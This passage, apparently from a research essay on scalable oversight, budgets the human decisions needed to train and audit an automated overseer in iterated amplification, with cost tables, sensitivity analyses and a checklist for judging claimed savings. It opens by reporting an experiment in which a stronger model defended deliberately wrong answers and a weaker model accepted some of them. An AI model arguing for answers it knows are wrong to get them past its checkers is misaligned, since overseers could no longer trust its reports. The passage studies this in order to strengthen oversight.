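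Direct measurements of how often a questioner misses a lie are still small. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to difficult science questions while the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned it. Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers when Sonnet simply argued for a plausible one, and 9.1% when Sonnet argued more strategically. With only 198 runs of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance. Even if Haiku had accepted none, 198 runs could not have ruled out a true rate of 1.5%. Developers who rely on an AI opponent to find errors should therefore have people check a random sample of the answers it leaves unchallenged.

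## A complete budget, worked through

The budget below starts from the example run, at two minutes per decision. It also assumes that H' leaves only 5% of the questions to people, that choosing those questions carefully cuts the human work another tenfold, and that people audit 3,000 of the decisions H' makes in each of the ten rounds.

| Step | Human decisions | Hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
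| People make every decision | 5,000,000 | 167,000 | Assumed |
| H' leaves 5% of questions to people | 250,000 | 8,300 | Assumed |
| Selection cuts that tenfold | 25,000 | 830 | Extrapolated from simulated choices |
| Audits in ten rounds | 30,000 more | 1,000 more | Calculated from an assumed error limit of 0.1% |
| Total | 55,000 | 1,800 | |

Checking H' now takes more human work than training it. The first two savings cut the training decisions 200-fold, but the total falls only 91-fold. Another tenfold cut in training decisions would only reduce the total from 55,000 to 32,500.

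Nobody has measured any of these factors in iterated amplification with real people, and the 5% is a guess. Asghari and colleagues measured a tenfold saving, but that was for choices between chatbot responses, and iterated amplification already gets part of that benefit.

Their saving also depends on scale. They project a much larger advantage at 1 million labels than at 20,000. If the trend extends to smaller numbers of labels, about 7,700 of theirs would match 25,000 ordinary ones, only about a threefold gain. The example run has 25,000 human decisions per round before selection, so a threefold gain may be more realistic if H' learns mainly from the current round. The total would then be about 113,000 decisions.

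Selection also depends on H'. In this budget, people work through only 500 of the 100,000 questions in each round, and H' has to handle the other 99,500. If H' isn't good enough to do that, people have to work through those questions too, and the total returns to 5 million.

### Why the published factors don't multiply

Other methods report large savings too, and it is tempting to multiply them all together.

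| Method | Reported reduction | Compared with | Performance | Who played the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection and continuous updates (Asghari and colleagues) | 10 times | RLHF on labels collected in advance | The same | A reward model |
| Written critiques for Qwen3-8B (Ye and Benton) | 3 to 50 times | An expert scoring every output | From 100% down to 35% of the gap recovered | A stronger language model |
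| People label only doubtful cases (Xu and colleagues) | About 15 times | Human labels for every case | Slightly better | Recorded human labels, corrected with a reward model |

If the factors for the critiques and H' are both 20, the product is 20 × 10 × 20 × 15 = 60,000. The whole run would then need 83 human decisions, or about eight per round, which isn't enough to complete two transcripts.

This fails partly because several methods save work on the same easy questions. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 questions are easy. H' can answer the easy ones, so it reduces the human work tenfold. A selection rule that skips them also reduces it tenfold. Multiplying the two savings would suggest that people need to answer only 100 questions, but with both methods they still need to answer all 1,000 hard ones.

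This kind of overlap also occurs in image classification. *On the Marginal Benefit of Active Learning* (Chan, Li and Oymak, 2020) combined active selection with methods that also learn from unlabelled images, and found that selection gave no additional benefit with the best of those methods. This result doesn't always hold. *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning* (2024) found that selection consistently beat random choice when the rule favoured labels that should improve the model's predictions.

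In a more recent test with language models, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collected labels on the latest model's responses and compared random selection with a rule based on the model's uncertainty. The rule didn't consistently improve win rate, and it made each cycle of choosing labels and updating the model take about 20 times as long. It did help one small model, Gemma-2B, which sometimes lost much of its general ability in harmlessness training with random selection.

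Asghari and colleagues, by contrast, found a large gain from selection even after adding continuous updates. The two studies used different selection rules, and Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, on models with at most 7 billion parameters. AI models supplied the labels in both studies. A developer therefore can't assume that selection will save labels, even in a run that already collects fresh ones.

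Savings can also depend on each other, so testing them separately can make each look nearly useless. Xu and colleagues found that adding human labels helped little until they also filtered the AI labels and gave the human ones extra weight. Filtering without any human labels helped just as little, raising a reward model's accuracy on conversations from 75.0% to 75.7%.

Simply pooling two kinds of data can be worse than using one. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human preference data with examples that AI models had written and labelled. They estimated that a human example cost $1.30 and an AI one between one and two cents. With $13,000 to spend, they tried mixtures that put 95% to 99% of the money into human data. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred Llama-3.1-8B's summaries to the reference summaries.

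| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Human only | 59% |
| AI only, best result at any budget | 72% |
| Mixtures | 52% to 56% |

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that mixing may dilute the better source. Xu and colleagues had more success with a mixture, but they didn't simply pool the labels.

Training on very few human labels can also make a model worse. When Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on human summary data alone, its win rate fell from 41% to 20% after 230 examples and took about 6,000 examples to recover. H' learns a different task, so the same threshold may not apply, but developers should check that 500 transcripts per round improve it.

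The most useful experiment would test each way of saving human judgments alone and then both together. *Rethinking deep active learning* (2019) did this for image classifiers with two uses of unlabelled images, pre-training on them and including them in the main training. Adding pre-training to the second method usually raised accuracy by about two percentage points. A developer could run the same test at a small scale with neither H' nor selection, with each alone, and with both.

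### A pessimistic and an optimistic version

In the pessimistic version, H' leaves 20% of questions to people, and selection saves nothing. Each audit turns up one error, so it needs about 4,700 human checks to show that the error rate is below 0.1%. Decisions take four minutes instead of two. In the optimistic version, H' leaves 1% of questions to people, and everything else stays as in the central estimate.

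| | Optimistic | Central | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training decisions | 5,000 | 25,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Audit checks | 30,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| Total decisions | 35,000 | 55,000 | 1,047,000 |
| Total hours | 1,200 | 1,800 | 70,000 |

The 5,000 training decisions in the optimistic version make up 1,000 transcripts. Zhang and colleagues' small model learned to divide up long texts from the same number of records, so it's conceivable that 1,000 transcripts would be enough. However, their model didn't have to learn anyone's value judgments.

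The optimistic version takes about a third fewer hours than the central one, while the pessimistic version takes 38 times as many. So if the assumptions are wrong, a developer who plans around the central estimate could go over budget by far more hours than they could save.

Changing one assumption at a time shows where the risk lies.

| Change to the central version | Decisions | Hours |
|---|---|---|
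| Error limit of 1% | 28,000 | 930 |
| H' leaves 20% of questions to people | 130,000 | 4,300 |
| Selection saves nothing | 280,000 | 9,300 |
| Error limit of 0.01% | 325,000 | 10,800 |
| One hour per decision | 55,000 | 55,000 |

The time per decision has the largest effect on the number of hours. The error limit has the largest effect on the number of decisions, slightly larger than that of selection. Developers can choose the error limit, but they have to find out whether selection works.

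Current models may also be unable to meet an error limit of 0.1%. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, an AI grader was wrong on 3.8% of criteria, even though the criteria were objective and human experts almost always agreed on them. An H' with that error rate would make about 114 errors in 3,000 decisions.

If passing requires 3,000 checks with no errors, people can stop at the first error, so they would find such a failure after about 26 checks on average. The developers would then have to improve H' and audit it again on a new sample. The budget above assumes that H' passes the first time in every round, so it includes no time for repairs.

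### When each judgment takes an expert an hour

Two minutes is far too short to judge some work. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared reports, spreadsheets and other work from tasks that take an expert seven hours on average, and each comparison took more than an hour.

At an hour per decision, the central version takes 55,000 hours, or a year's work for 27 people. The pessimistic version takes more than 1 million hours, and the run without any savings takes 5 million. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) valued lawyers' time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on who supplied the lawyers. At those rates, the central version would cost between $7 million and $55 million.

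Expert judgments can take minutes rather than an hour. The lawyers in that study made 3,069 judgments of AI-written legal work, using time worth about $48,500. That is about $16 per judgment, or between one and eight minutes, depending on how much of the time was valued at each rate. Comparing two pieces of work took less than half as long as scoring with a rubric. Comparisons also identified the better work 67% of the time, versus 54% for rubric scores. A developer who needs experts should therefore try comparisons before paying for rubric scores.

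Another problem is that an error limit of 0.1% makes no sense for judgments on which experts often disagree. In the GDPval study, experts agreed with each other on only 71% of comparisons. If H' agreed with an expert as often as another expert would, 3,000 checks would still produce about 870 disagreements, and nobody could say which of them were errors.

Developers could instead test whether H' agrees with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader that agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Measuring agreement to within two points takes about 2,000 checks. At an hour per check, ten rounds of audits would take 20,000 hours.

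### Judging someone else's budget

When a developer claims that a method needs few human judgments, the following procedure can help a reader decide how much of the claimed saving to believe.

1. Convert the count into hours. Find out what a person had to read and write for each judgment, and add any rubrics, example critiques or corrections that the count leaves out.

2. Find out who played the human. If it was a program or another model, ask for a trial with a few hundred real judgments before relying on the figure.

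3. Check the baseline. A new method may differ from the old one in several ways, so ask how much of the saving remains when everything else stays the same. If the budget combines two savings, ask for the four-way test. Until someone has run it, count only the larger saving. For the example run, that means keeping the saving from H' and dropping selection, which gives 280,000 decisions.

4. Ask how much performance the cheaper method recovered. Developers can calculate this only if they also train a model with full supervision. Nobody can do that for a full-scale run without paying for the judgments that the method is supposed to save, so ask how large the comparison was.

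5. Look for the cost of checking. The budget should include audits in every round, tests for over-optimization and repeated audits after a failure. It should also include any human labels that went into building the cheaper overseer or the standard used to judge it.

6. Ask what result would show that the saving had failed, and whether the developers chose it before the run. For example, they could set aside 1,000 random questions and have people work through them with X's help. Other people would then compare each answer with the one that H' gave, without knowing which was which. At five decisions per question and one per comparison, this takes 6,000 decisions, or 200 hours at two minutes each. If the people's answers win more than 55% of the comparisons, H' is measurably worse than the overseer it replaced. The developers should also report the result separately for questions that turn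 on value judgments, because H' could do well on average and still get most of those wrong.
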